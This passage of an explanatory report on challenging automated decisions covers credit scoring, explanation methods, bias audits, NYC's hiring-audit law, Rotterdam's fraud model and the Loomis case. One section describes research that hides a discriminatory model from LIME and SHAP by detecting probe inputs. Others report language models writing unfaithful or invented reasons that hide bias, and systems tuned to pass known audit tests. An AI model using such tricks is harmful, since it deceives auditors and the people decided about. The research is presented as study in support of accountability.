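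In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that sharing a model excludes more people. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will be left without a job however the firms rank them. Even if two firms use the same ranking, once the first hires its top candidate, the second-ranked candidate may be the best one available to the other. Hedden and Raghavan accept that varied models would lead to more people being hired if every firm hired everyone above a fixed score, but point out that this assumes extra jobs.

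Their argument works better for jobs than for loans. Lenders don't have a fixed number of loans, and the invented lender approves everyone who scores 480 or more. With ten different formulas in the market, more people would find a lender. Some of them would be bad risks who had found the one formula that scored them too high, so the lenders would pay for part of the improvement.

Varied models can also lead to better decisions overall. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed mathematically that the overall quality of firms' decisions can fall when they all switch to the same, more accurate algorithm. Independent judgments bring in more information than one shared judgment does. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) points out that none of this helps where there is only one decision maker, such as a national immigration office.

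### A less discriminatory model

In American law, alternative models matter most in discrimination cases. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be unlawful because it disadvantages a protected group, even if nobody intended it to. After the plaintiff shows the disadvantage, the firm can defend the practice by showing that it serves a legitimate purpose. A lender might show, for example, that its credit score predicts default reasonably well. The plaintiff can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the purpose equally well and disadvantage the group less.

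*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains why multiplicity matters for that last step. If many models are equally accurate, some will probably produce better outcomes for the group than others. For example, Singh and Castillo used the Catalan data to compare their simple points-based models with CatBoost, a more complex method that an outside audit had recommended. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to people who reoffend and people who don't, was 70.0 percent for the simple models and 70.7 percent for CatBoost. But the largest gap between groups in false alarm rates was 2.5 percentage points for the simple models and 11.4 for CatBoost.

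The same study shows why a plaintiff should test an alternative on new cases. The simple models had looked worse than CatBoost on the data used to build the models, with a gap of 30.1 points compared with CatBoost's 17.8.

Plaintiffs can rarely run such a comparison, because the firm has the data. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) therefore argues that firms should have to make reasonable efforts to search for better alternatives, since one nearly always exists. This would also help people who never sue, because a firm would have to look for a better alternative before it refused anyone.

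The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its credit rules effective July 21, 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The rules had recognised it since 1977. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes that it still applies to home loans under the Fair Housing Act and to other credit under some state laws, so the change mainly affects credit cards, car loans and personal loans.

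Even in its strongest form, the doctrine protects people only as members of a group. If S' would approve the applicant but treat women or minorities no better than S does, she has no claim under it, no matter how many equally accurate formulas would have given her the loan.

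## Can an explanation give a person grounds for a challenge?

A refused applicant is more likely to ask for a reason than for a comparison of models. The reason might help her get approved next time or show that the refusal was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that research on explaining automated decisions has concentrated on the first use.

### Readable models and feature attributions

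The simplest way to explain a score is to compute it with a model that people can read. The invented formula S = 500 + 10h − 2d is one example, and short decision trees are another. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) note in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that complex models are often more accurate, but the difference can be small. In the Catalan prison data, simple points-based models came within one percentage point of a complex one.

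A lender that uses a complex model can still produce explanations after the fact. Feature attribution gives each input a number for how much it raised or lowered the score. The best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, run the model on altered versions of the applicant's data and record how the output changes, without examining the model's internal workings.

LIME fits a simple linear formula, g, to the behaviour of the model, f, near the applicant. As Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, set out, it chooses the g that minimises

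Σ π(x′) × [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

The x′ are the made-up variations, π gives more weight to those closest to the applicant, and Ω penalises a formula with many inputs. The weights in g are the explanation. For the invented score, LIME would find weights of about +10 and −2, because its formula is already linear.

SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a team's winnings among its players. SHAP starts from the average score of a comparison group, fills in the applicant's real data one input at a time, and averages each input's effect over every possible order. The effects add up to the difference between her score and the group's average score. For a linear formula, each input's effect is its weight multiplied by the difference between her value and the group's average for that input.

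The applicant has four years of history and debt of 45 percent, and scores 450. The averages in this table are invented.

| Comparison group | Average history | Average debt | Average score | Effect of her history | Effect of her debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 5 years | 25% | 500 | −10 | −40 |
| Applicants who only just passed | 6 years | 40% | 480 | −20 | −10 |

The first comparison makes debt the main reason for her refusal, and the second makes it her short history, even though neither the formula nor her data has changed. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, report that the official commentary on American credit rules suggests both comparisons for choosing the reasons given in a refusal notice.

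### The smallest change that would reverse the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes how a person's data would have had to differ for the outcome to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed it in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* as an explanation that people could use without understanding the model. In their example, a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that the lender would have approved the loan if their income had been £45,000.

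To find a counterfactual, a computer keeps the model fixed and searches for altered data, x′, that are close to the applicant's real data, x, and produce a target score, y′:

min over x′, max over λ: λ × [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the target, and the second penalises moving far from the real data. The computer raises λ, the weight on the first term, until the altered data score close enough to the target.

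The result depends on how the method measures distance, d, because a year of history and a percentage point of debt have no common unit. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the input's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance between people's values and the middle value:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

This tends to produce explanations that change only a few inputs, which makes them easier to understand.

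The applicant is 30 points short of 480. She passes if her debt falls to 30 percent or her history rises to seven years. She also passes with five years of history and 35 percent debt, or six years and 40 percent. Suppose the MAD for debt is 10 percentage points. If the lender's customers vary widely in age, the MAD for history might be six years. Three more years of history then count as a distance of 0.5 and a 15-point drop in debt as 1.5, so the method reports history. If most customers are young and the MAD for history is one year, three more years count as a distance of 3, which is more than the 1.5 for debt, so the method reports debt.

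Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, objected that such a search may recommend a change that nobody can make, such as becoming younger. They search for an action, a, instead:

minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approval and a ∈ A(x)

A(x) is the set of changes open to this person. Her age is fixed, her level of education can only rise, and her number of credit cards must be a whole number. For linear models, the method either finds the easiest change in A(x) that would alter the decision or proves that none exists.

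If the applicant needs the loan this year, she cannot wait to build three more years of history, so she would need to reduce her debt to 30 percent to pass. If the lender raised its cut-off to 520, nobody with less than two years of history could pass this year, even with no debt.

### Who chooses which change to report?

A lender could truthfully tell an applicant either "your history would have to be seven years" or "your debt would have to be 30 percent." She would have to wait to meet the first condition, but she could meet the second by paying something off. The lender has to choose which explanation to give her, or choose a method that selects one.

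Even after excluding impossible changes, the lender still has to choose which of the remaining changes to report. It doesn't know whether the applicant expects an inheritance or is about to lose her job. Barocas and colleagues point out that the lender could give well-tailored advice only by collecting much more information about her private life. The lender also may not have her interests in mind. For example, it could tell her what change would qualify her for a high-interest loan without mentioning what she would need for a cheaper one.

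Advice about one input can also fail if following it changes another. Suppose the applicant repays enough to bring her debt down to 30 percent, but closes her oldest account in the process. If the credit bureau then counts only two years of history, she scores 500 + 20 − 60 = 460 and the lender refuses her again.

When a model has more inputs, the lender has more explanations to choose from. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) used a common type of complex model on German loan data with 20 inputs and found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. They stress that a bank and an applicant who disputes its decision have opposed interests, so the bank has no reason to pick the explanation that would help her most. Giving her all of them would solve that problem, but Barocas and colleagues warn that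 enough counterfactuals would reveal the model, which lenders want to keep secret.

### Why advice is not an objection

Like other advice on recourse, a counterfactual takes the rule and the data as given, so it is little help to someone who disputes the rule. If the applicant is told to bring her debt down to 30 percent but wants to dispute why debt counts double, or why the cut-off is 480, the counterfactual gives her no grounds for doing so.

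Stewart (2026) argues in *Beyond Explanation* that a person contesting a decision needs to direct the inquiry herself, but the organisation controls what goes into an explanation. Stewart therefore wants people to be able to test a system with altered inputs. Huang and Grote propose a limited number of such tests.

Some scholars hope that people can find errors by comparing an explanation with common sense, but Freiesleben and colleagues show that a conflict between the two does not prove a particular decision wrong. Suppose LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would raise an applicant's chance of approval. This looks absurd, so she might conclude that the model is faulty. If her intuition is right, the model must be inaccurate somewhere near her data, but its decision about her may still be correct.

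They reach a similar conclusion about counterfactuals. An applicant may learn that the lender would have approved someone almost identical to her. If the two deserve the same answer, the lender has made a mistake about one of them, but the mistake may have been approving the other person. The explanation gives her a reason to ask for a review, but it isn't enough for her to win it.

### When a counterfactual exposes an error

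In the case of the paid-off car loan, the lender lists the applicant's debt as 45 percent instead of 28. If her letter reads "We would have approved you if your debt had been 30 percent instead of 45," she can spot the mistake, because she knows her debt is already below 30. A letter about seven years of history would describe the formula just as accurately, but she would learn nothing about the debt figure and might wait three years for a loan she already qualifies for.

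Wachter and colleagues value counterfactuals partly because they show people which data to check. This matters when a file is large. Pasquale (2025), in *Data Access and AI Explainability*, imagines a lender that uses 500 facts about each borrower, including websites visited, groceries bought and music played. A borrower who received all 500 might not know where to start. But Huang and Grote call counterfactuals an inefficient way to find errors in data, and the letter about history shows why. Pasquale treats access to one's data and an explanation of how that data is used as separate rights, and the applicant would do best with both.

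A counterfactual can also reveal that a model uses something it should not. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and admission test scores. The data were known to produce models biased against Black students. The researchers asked what would give each of five students an average predicted grade. For the three white students, only the test score had to change, but for both Black students the counterfactual also changed their race to white.

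That is strong evidence that the network used race. But a person whose counterfactual does not mention race cannot conclude that the network ignored hers, because the white students' explanations came from the same network and did not mention race either.

An explanation that gives useful advice can be poor evidence for a challenge. People cannot change their race, so a method like that of Ustun and colleagues would leave race out and recommend a higher test score. Barocas and colleagues warn that explanations built around easy changes may hide a decision's dependence on facts that people cannot change, and may lead them to believe that the result was within their control.

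Applying Ustun and colleagues' method to many people can produce evidence against the rule itself. Using data on 30,000 credit card customers, they found that some of their models left certain people with no way to gain approval. They traced this to an input that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted, and suggested replacing it with one for recent defaults.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on borrowers aged 35 and over, then tested it on younger people as well. To pass, the typical young adult it refused would have had to move at least one input by 66 percentiles, compared with 14 for a model trained on all ages. This difference would support an objection that the first model treats young people unfairly, but no applicant could have discovered it from her own refusal letter.

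### Explanations that hide the real reason

Slack and colleagues tested whether a dishonest organisation could use a discriminatory model and still produce innocent explanations. They exploited the way LIME and SHAP work. Both methods run a model on made-up people, whose data often look unlike anyone real. The researchers therefore trained a detector to tell the two apart and built a model with two rules:

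e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real person, and ψ(x) otherwise

The rule f discriminates and the rule ψ is harmless. Real people get decisions from f, while the explanation mostly describes ψ.

In the criminal justice version, f labelled every African American defendant high risk and everyone else low risk. The table shows how often the harmless rule, ψ, kept the sensitive factor from ranking first in the explanation when ψ used a single input.

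| Data | Sensitive factor | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,172 defendants scored by COMPAS | Race | 100% | 84% |
| 1,994 American communities | Share of white residents | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 German loan applicants | Gender | 91% | 85% |

The deception worked less well against SHAP than against LIME. The models built to fool LIME made the same decisions about real cases as the openly discriminatory ones. Those built to fool SHAP matched the openly discriminatory models in only 75 to 91 percent of cases, so they discriminated less. Models designed to fool LIME also failed to fool SHAP, so an examiner has reason to use both. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against the attack.

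The models were deliberately extreme, and the experiment does not show that any lender has done this. Bordt and colleagues think a review of the code could catch such a trick. They worry more about an organisation that tries several explanation methods and settings and keeps the result it likes best, because each choice would look reasonable to a reviewer.

### When the methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues measured how much choice an organisation would have between explanations of the same prediction. They applied six attribution methods to models trained on four datasets, including COMPAS scores and German loans, and compared the resulting explanations.

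A neural network trained on the COMPAS data had only seven inputs, which each explanation method ranked by importance. Ten of the 15 pairs of methods produced opposed rankings for several defendants, with inputs near the top of one list tending to be near the bottom of the other. Disagreement was generally worse on the German loan data, which had 20 inputs. On news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the most important words. But LIME and SHAP agreed well on images, with a rank correlation of about 0.9.

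LIME and SHAP can disagree without either being wrong. In the invented case, LIME estimates the effect of one more point of debt, while SHAP shows how the applicant's debt compares with other people's. The disagreement becomes a problem when a letter presents one of these results as *the* reason for the decision. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complex model's decision generally has no single true reason, so nobody can show that the lender chose the wrong one.

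People who use explanation methods have no agreed way to settle conflicts between explanations. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often met such conflicts. In a separate study, the researchers showed participants conflicting explanations and asked which they would trust. In 86 percent of the answers about how they resolve disagreements, participants relied on an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

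*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. This would leave an organisation less room to choose between conflicting explanations. But the methods could agree and still be wrong, because they could all miss the same discriminatory rule.

### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

An accurate explanation may still not help its reader. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who found that supposedly readable models can make people worse at detecting and correcting a model's mistakes. They also cite Kaur and colleagues, who found that data scientists misunderstood the explanation tools they were using. A refused applicant working alone is unlikely to understand these tools better than data scientists do.

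Explanations can also make people less inclined to object. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes a study in which people were more likely to consider a decision fair when they received clear, individual reasons, whether a person or a machine had made the decision. This effect is welcome when the decision is right, but a well-written explanation of a wrong decision may deter someone who should have complained.

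*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) provides more encouraging evidence. In this experiment, 48 participants made parole decisions without help, with an AI system, and with an AI system that also gave explanations based on definitions of fairness. The explanations made the decisions fairer, but the researchers generated them with a random number generator rather than a working model. The result therefore shows how people might use good explanations, not whether current methods can supply them. The participants were also in the position of the officials, and none of these studies shows that a refused applicant can find the error in her own case.

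### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can turn a table of attributions into a readable letter. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) tested how accurately several models do this, using SHAP values for unfavourable decisions in four datasets. The models nearly always stated the predicted probability correctly, but they sometimes got the direction of an input's effect wrong. In 86 percent of those errors, the letter presented a factor that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the unfavourable decision.

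Some of these errors came from the language models' expectations. In the German loan data, having no checking account counted in an applicant's favour, but it sounds like a weakness and the language models tended to describe it as one. In other cases, they found nothing in the data to support the refusal and made up a reason.

An applicant who received such a letter might spend months correcting something that had helped her. The accurate probability would make the false reason more believable. The more expensive models made fewer errors, so better models may reduce the problem. A lender can also check each letter against the SHAP values before sending it, but a letter that passes will still have all the weaknesses of SHAP.

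The difficulty is greater when a language model makes a decision and then explains it, because there may be no table to check the explanation against. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which omit something that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite something that did not. In its example, a model compares a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job and favours the woman by 74 to 26 percent. The explanation is incomplete if it mentions only their personalities when their sex also affected the answer.

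*Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares the factors that a model cites with those that influence its answers. One of its experiments asked GPT-3.5, an older model, to choose between two candidates. The questions invited stereotypes but also included weak evidence about each person, which the model could cite to justify a biased choice. The study found that explanations sometimes hid the influence of social bias.

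People may also receive explanations of unequal quality. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a hypothetical system that rejects two equally qualified candidates. The system tells the candidate with a stereotypically white man's name about a specific gap that he could address. It tells the candidate with a Black woman's name only that she does not appear to meet the requirements. Only he has a stated reason that he could dispute.

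A language model's written reasons for a decision are poor evidence of how it reached that decision. They can still be useful to the person who receives them, because they commit the organisation to a claim that she can test. If the organisation writes that it refused her application because of three missed payments, and her bank statements show none, it should have to withdraw the refusal or defend it on other grounds.

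Suppose a letter says that an application was refused because of missed payments. If the missed payments never influenced the model, removing them from the file will not change the refusal, and the model can easily write another plausible reason. Generating a new letter should therefore not be enough to answer a challenge. To find out whether the stated reason mattered, someone has to run the same version of the model again without the missed payments. A language model's answers can vary by chance, so they would need to repeat the test several times, which is possible only if the organisation has kept the model and everything it was given.

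## What can an audit find that one person cannot?

An audit is a structured examination of how a system behaves. An auditor's main advantage over a single complainant is that she can compare cases. Rerunning one decision can show whether a stated reason was the real one, but finding out whether the system makes more mistakes about women than about men requires looking at many decisions.

Suppose a hiring tool assesses 100 men and 100 women and advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The 50 men and 60 women it rejects all get the same letter, so none of them can tell from it that men advanced at a higher rate. Even all 200 results would not settle whether the tool treats the sexes differently, because a tool that treated them alike would still produce a gap of at least ten percentage points by chance about one time in six. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, chance would almost never produce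 such a gap.

Unequal error rates are harder to find because the auditor also needs to know what happened later. A defendant who stays out of trouble after a high-risk rating knows the rating was wrong about him, but he cannot tell from his own case that such mistakes were more common for Black defendants, as ProPublica found by following thousands of cases. A proxy can escape notice in the same way. The bias in the hospital software became visible only when Obermeyer and colleagues compared the illnesses of patients with the same score.

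### What the auditor can see

An auditor's conclusions depend on her access to the system.

| Access | What the auditor does | What she can establish | What she may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Submits invented applicants who differ in one respect | Whether that difference changes the organisation's response, including any human part of it | The cause, and how real applicants fare |
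| Queries | Feeds chosen inputs to the software and reads the outputs | How the software responds to those inputs | Rare faults, wrong data on file, and what staff do with the output |
| Model and data | Inspects the learned weights and the training data | What the model relies on and which past decisions it learned from | Whether staff follow the model |
| Documents and logs | Reads design papers, earlier tests and records of decisions | Who chose the proxy and the cut-off, and what happened in real cases | Anything that nobody wrote down |

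Casper, Kolt and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that querying a model is not enough to audit it rigorously. They call query access "black-box", access to the model's inner workings "white-box", and access to training data, documents and other background information "outside-the-box".

Nobody can try every input, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. If a fault affects one case in 100,000, an auditor who submits 10,000 random cases has only about a 10 percent chance of seeing it. An auditor using only queries also cannot test the parts of a system separately, so a filter that removes offensive answers may hide what the underlying model would have produced.

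A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the system's outputs on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Volkswagen did something similar with its engines. An auditor can make this harder by keeping her test cases secret or by drawing them from real decisions, but to use real decisions she needs the organisation's records.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that an informative audit needs at least query access. They point out that query access works with any kind of model and carries less risk than deeper access. It also yields direct evidence of how the system behaves, which documentation may not. They leave open when an auditor needs more, so they don't really contradict Casper and colleagues.

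How much more she needs depends on the system. She could recover the invented credit formula from queries alone, but not a model with hundreds of inputs.

Companies often resist giving auditors deeper access because they fear leaks. Casper and colleagues describe a compromise in which auditors can run any test on the model through an interface that prevents them from copying it.

What an audit can find also depends on who performs it. Developers do most of the testing of their own commercial systems and decide which results to publish. An outside firm may see a lot, but usually only what its client provides. Government auditors may have legal powers to demand records. Journalists and academics often start with what the public can see, and may not know which systems exist. A state audit criticised New York City for relying on its agencies to report their own AI tools, according to City & State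 (2026).

### The records an audit needs

An auditor who arrives after a decision can examine only what somebody kept. For each case, the organisation should store:

- the version of the model that produced the score
- the inputs as they stood on the day, including any that the bureau has since corrected
- the output, meaning the score itself as well as the approval or refusal
- the cut-off then in force
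- any change that a person made to the result, with that person's name
- the reasons for the change, without which nobody can tell a sensible exception from a favour.

To compare groups, an auditor also needs to know who belongs to each group, so somebody has to collect information on race, sex or age and keep it from the people making decisions. Cryptographic commitments can show that nobody changed the records afterwards.

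*Pramana* (2026), a proposal for recording the evidence behind automated claims, points out that an auditor without a record for each candidate has to reconstruct the scoring from logs. Such a record would also help a rejected candidate contest the decision.

### Compulsory audits in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It forbids employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

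The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each racial and sex group, which is the share of the group that the tool selects divided by the share for the most selected group. In the example of the 200 applicants, the women's ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8. That just satisfies the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has met its duty under this law and may keep using the tool.

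Few employers published audits. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 in the first six months. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for more, and by early November 2024 they had found 116 audits in 44 reports from 31 organisations. They found audits for about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that more than 98 percent of those companies use software to track applicants.

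This gap does not show that nearly all large companies broke the law, because some tracking software may not score anyone and the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that a tool meets this test if an employer relies on its output alone, weighs it more heavily than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools qualify. An earlier search by Wright and colleagues, which Gerchick and colleagues summarise, found 13 audit reports. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or fell outside it.

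In 53 percent of the published audits, at least one impact ratio fell below 0.8, always in a comparison that involved race. But the figures are hard to trust, whether they suggest bias or not, mainly because 83 percent of the audits lacked data on the race or sex of some applicants.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing applicants could matter. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* applicants are of unknown group, then the group's true selection rate lies between these limits:

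s/(a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(a + x)

Suppose the tool also assessed 50 people of unknown sex. If all of them were women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 27 percent (40/150) to 60 percent (90/150). With the men's rate still at 50 percent, the impact ratio could be as low as 0.53 or as high as 1.2. When the researchers applied this method to the published audits, 70 percent of the ratios had a lower limit below 0.8. They concede that the people whose group was unknown are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these people resembled those whose group was known, the figure fell to 28 percent.

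The law's measure for scoring tools has a separate weakness, because the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median, but employers don't usually set their cut-off there. If there are 100 men and 100 women, with 50 of each above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 18 of those are men, the ratio at the real cut-off is 2/18, or 0.11. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, found that the measure can fail this way on real recruitment data as well as in theory.

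The ratios also cover only race and sex, so a tool that rejected everyone over 50 could pass. Equal totals for men and women can hide sex discrimination if a tool marks down mothers and favours women without children.

The audit a rejected candidate reads may include few or none of that employer's own decisions, because auditors may pool data from many employers that use the same tool. When there is too little real data, auditors may use invented "test data". Some generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, so nobody can learn anything about the tool from those results. Gerchick and colleagues also could not find the date of first use in 86 percent of the audits, and without version numbers they could not tell whether a change between 2023 and 2024 came from a new tool or new applicants.

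### Two years of weak enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, with fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day. It relied on complaints, but reported in testimony on a City Council bill that it had not received a significant number of them. In the same testimony, it described its "education-first approach".

The New York State Comptroller examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement ineffective. DLA Piper reports that the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. The low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that candidates had nothing to complain about. The department had also reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems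 in the same set.

The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, including proper routing of complaints and demonstrations of the tools. It has since become more aggressive in general. The law firm WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new analytics division under Commissioner Sam Levine, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Better enforcement should produce more audits, but they will have the same gaps unless the city changes what it asks auditors to measure.

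### Who pays the auditor?

Under Local Law 144, the employer chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who reports bad results may lose the client, and an employer that expects them can look for a more lenient firm. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that declared whether tools had "passed" its standards, even where it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which this firm had failed a tool in any respect. The firm may have been lenient, or employers whose tools failed may have kept the results private, and a candidate who reads that a tool "passed" can't tell which explanation is right.

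Some auditors want stricter rules. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who work for the audit firm Eticas.ai, criticise the law's measures and data requirements. Stricter rules would bring such firms more work, but the outside evidence supports their criticism. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes audits under the same law that add a review of the company's governance and risks to the required statistics, though an employer that wants only the minimum can hire another auditor.

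Licensing auditors and having a regulator assign them would both help. Gerchick and colleagues also suggest rewards for people who discover bias, like those software companies pay for reports of security flaws. None of these measures would help much if the audited company could still decide which data the auditor sees.

### Reconstructing Rotterdam's fraud model

Journalists investigating Rotterdam worked independently of any client, but they had to fight for access. From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city used a machine-learning model, built with the consulting firm Accenture, to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their supposed risk of fraud. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people a year on average.

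Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes how reporters made more than 100 freedom of information requests in a dozen countries over two years. Of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam agreed to share its code. The city handed over the model when it faced possible court action. The reporters received the training data by accident, according to Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023).

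Because they had the model, the reporters could examine its design and all 315 inputs, and compare its scores for different groups. The inputs included age, sex, language skills, the length of a person's last relationship and caseworkers' comments. If a caseworker noted signs of low self-esteem, the model treated the note as grounds for suspicion. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the model discriminated by ethnicity, age, gender and parenthood. *Rotterdam Risk Score*, an interactive reconstruction of the system, notes that language skill can be a proxy for ethnicity.

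Experts who spoke to the reporters judged the model little better than random selection. If they were right, the city could have chosen people at random, caught about as many, and avoided singling out any group. One possible cause is the training data, which came from 12,707 earlier investigations (PS News, 2023). If officials had investigated some kinds of people more often or more thoroughly, the model would have learned those habits along with any real signs of fraud.

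Access to the model and the training data made this analysis possible, but that access came after Rotterdam had paused the model in 2021, following a review by government-backed auditors. According to a WIRED story republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the auditors found a risk of biased results. They also found that residents could not tell whether the model had flagged them, so residents had no way to contest their rankings.

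### Audits or appeals?

A regulator with a small budget could reasonably spend it all on audits. An appeal corrects one decision, and only for someone with the time and confidence to complain. An audit that leads to a better model improves later decisions, including those about people who would never have appealed. Lighthouse Reports describes Imane, a Moroccan-born mother of two in Rotterdam, whom the city investigated repeatedly although she had done nothing wrong. Clearing her each time did not change the model that ranked her.

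But audits miss errors that an appeal would catch. In the invented lender's case, only the applicant with the paid-off car loan knows that the debt figure is wrong. An auditor who reran the lender's decisions would use the same figure and confirm the applicant's score of 450.

An audit may also prove discrimination without showing whom it harmed. If the hiring tool had advanced women at the men's rate, ten more women would have advanced, but the totals don't show which ten of the 60 who were rejected. A favourable audit may even weaken a rejected woman's case if the employer cites it as proof that the tool was fair to her, although a tool with an impact ratio of 1 can still misread any number of résumés.

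Audits and individual complaints can supply evidence for each other. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) observes that audits concentrate on a few kinds of decision and a few measures, and that research on auditing has found that the work of discovering new harms is neglected. Complaints can help uncover those harms. About 1,000 Universal Credit claimants had disputed their earnings figures, and an official who sorted those disputes by payday and claim date might have discovered the fault years before the court did. An audit, in turn, gives someone appealing a decision evidence about the rule behind it. A Rotterdam resident who could show that the model was barely better than chance would have had a strong argument against an investigation based on her score alone.

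An audit helps people who were already refused only if someone reopens their cases. An auditor who finds the mistyped weight in the lender's software can have the lender rerun its stored decisions with the correct formula and write to everyone who should have passed. Local Law 144 does not require employers to recheck past decisions or notify the people affected.

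## What has happened when people took scores to court?

A court can order an organisation to reopen old cases, while an auditor can only advise it to. A court can also make the organisation hand over records that it would never have shown an applicant. Challengers won most of the best-known cases, though seldom by proving that a particular person's score was wrong.

### The defendant who could not check his score

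Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with Loomis's COMPAS scores, which put him at high risk on all three of the tool's scales. The prosecutor cited the scores, although the report warned that they were not meant to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk scores. The two sentences totaled eleven years, six of them in prison.

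Northpointe, which made COMPAS, treated the weights in its formula as a trade secret. Loomis argued that this kept him from checking his score and so violated his right to be sentenced on accurate information. He also objected that the score described a group rather than him, and that it took his sex into account. Because the formula was secret, neither side knew how it used sex. Loomis thought it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state thought it only compared men with other men.

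The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis had relied on a 1977 case in which a judge based a death sentence partly on a report that the defence never saw. The Wisconsin justices thought Loomis was in a better position because he had the same report as the judge, including a list of 21 questions and answers about his record. He could therefore contest any inputs that were wrong, such as the count of 12 arrests. But if Northpointe's software had applied a wrong weight, neither he nor the judge could have found out.

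Loomis lost mainly because he could not show that the score had made a difference. The trial judge said afterwards that he would have imposed the same sentence without it, and Loomis's lawyer accepted that he would not have challenged the sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. The Wisconsin Supreme Court concluded that the judge had given the score little or no weight. The judge was defending his own sentence, so his account of what influenced it may not be reliable, but Loomis had no way to disprove it.

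The decision did restrict the use of COMPAS. Wisconsin judges may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely stay in the community. They must give reasons for the sentence that are independent of the score. Reports containing the scores must also carry a warning that the weights are secret, the scores rely on group data, there are doubts about racial bias, no validation study has been done in Wisconsin, and Northpointe did not develop the tool for sentencing.

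Such a warning may make judges more cautious, but it does not help anyone check a score. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court did not understand COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and received few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief about the tool, but the majority had refused the offer.

### Teachers who could not repeat the calculation

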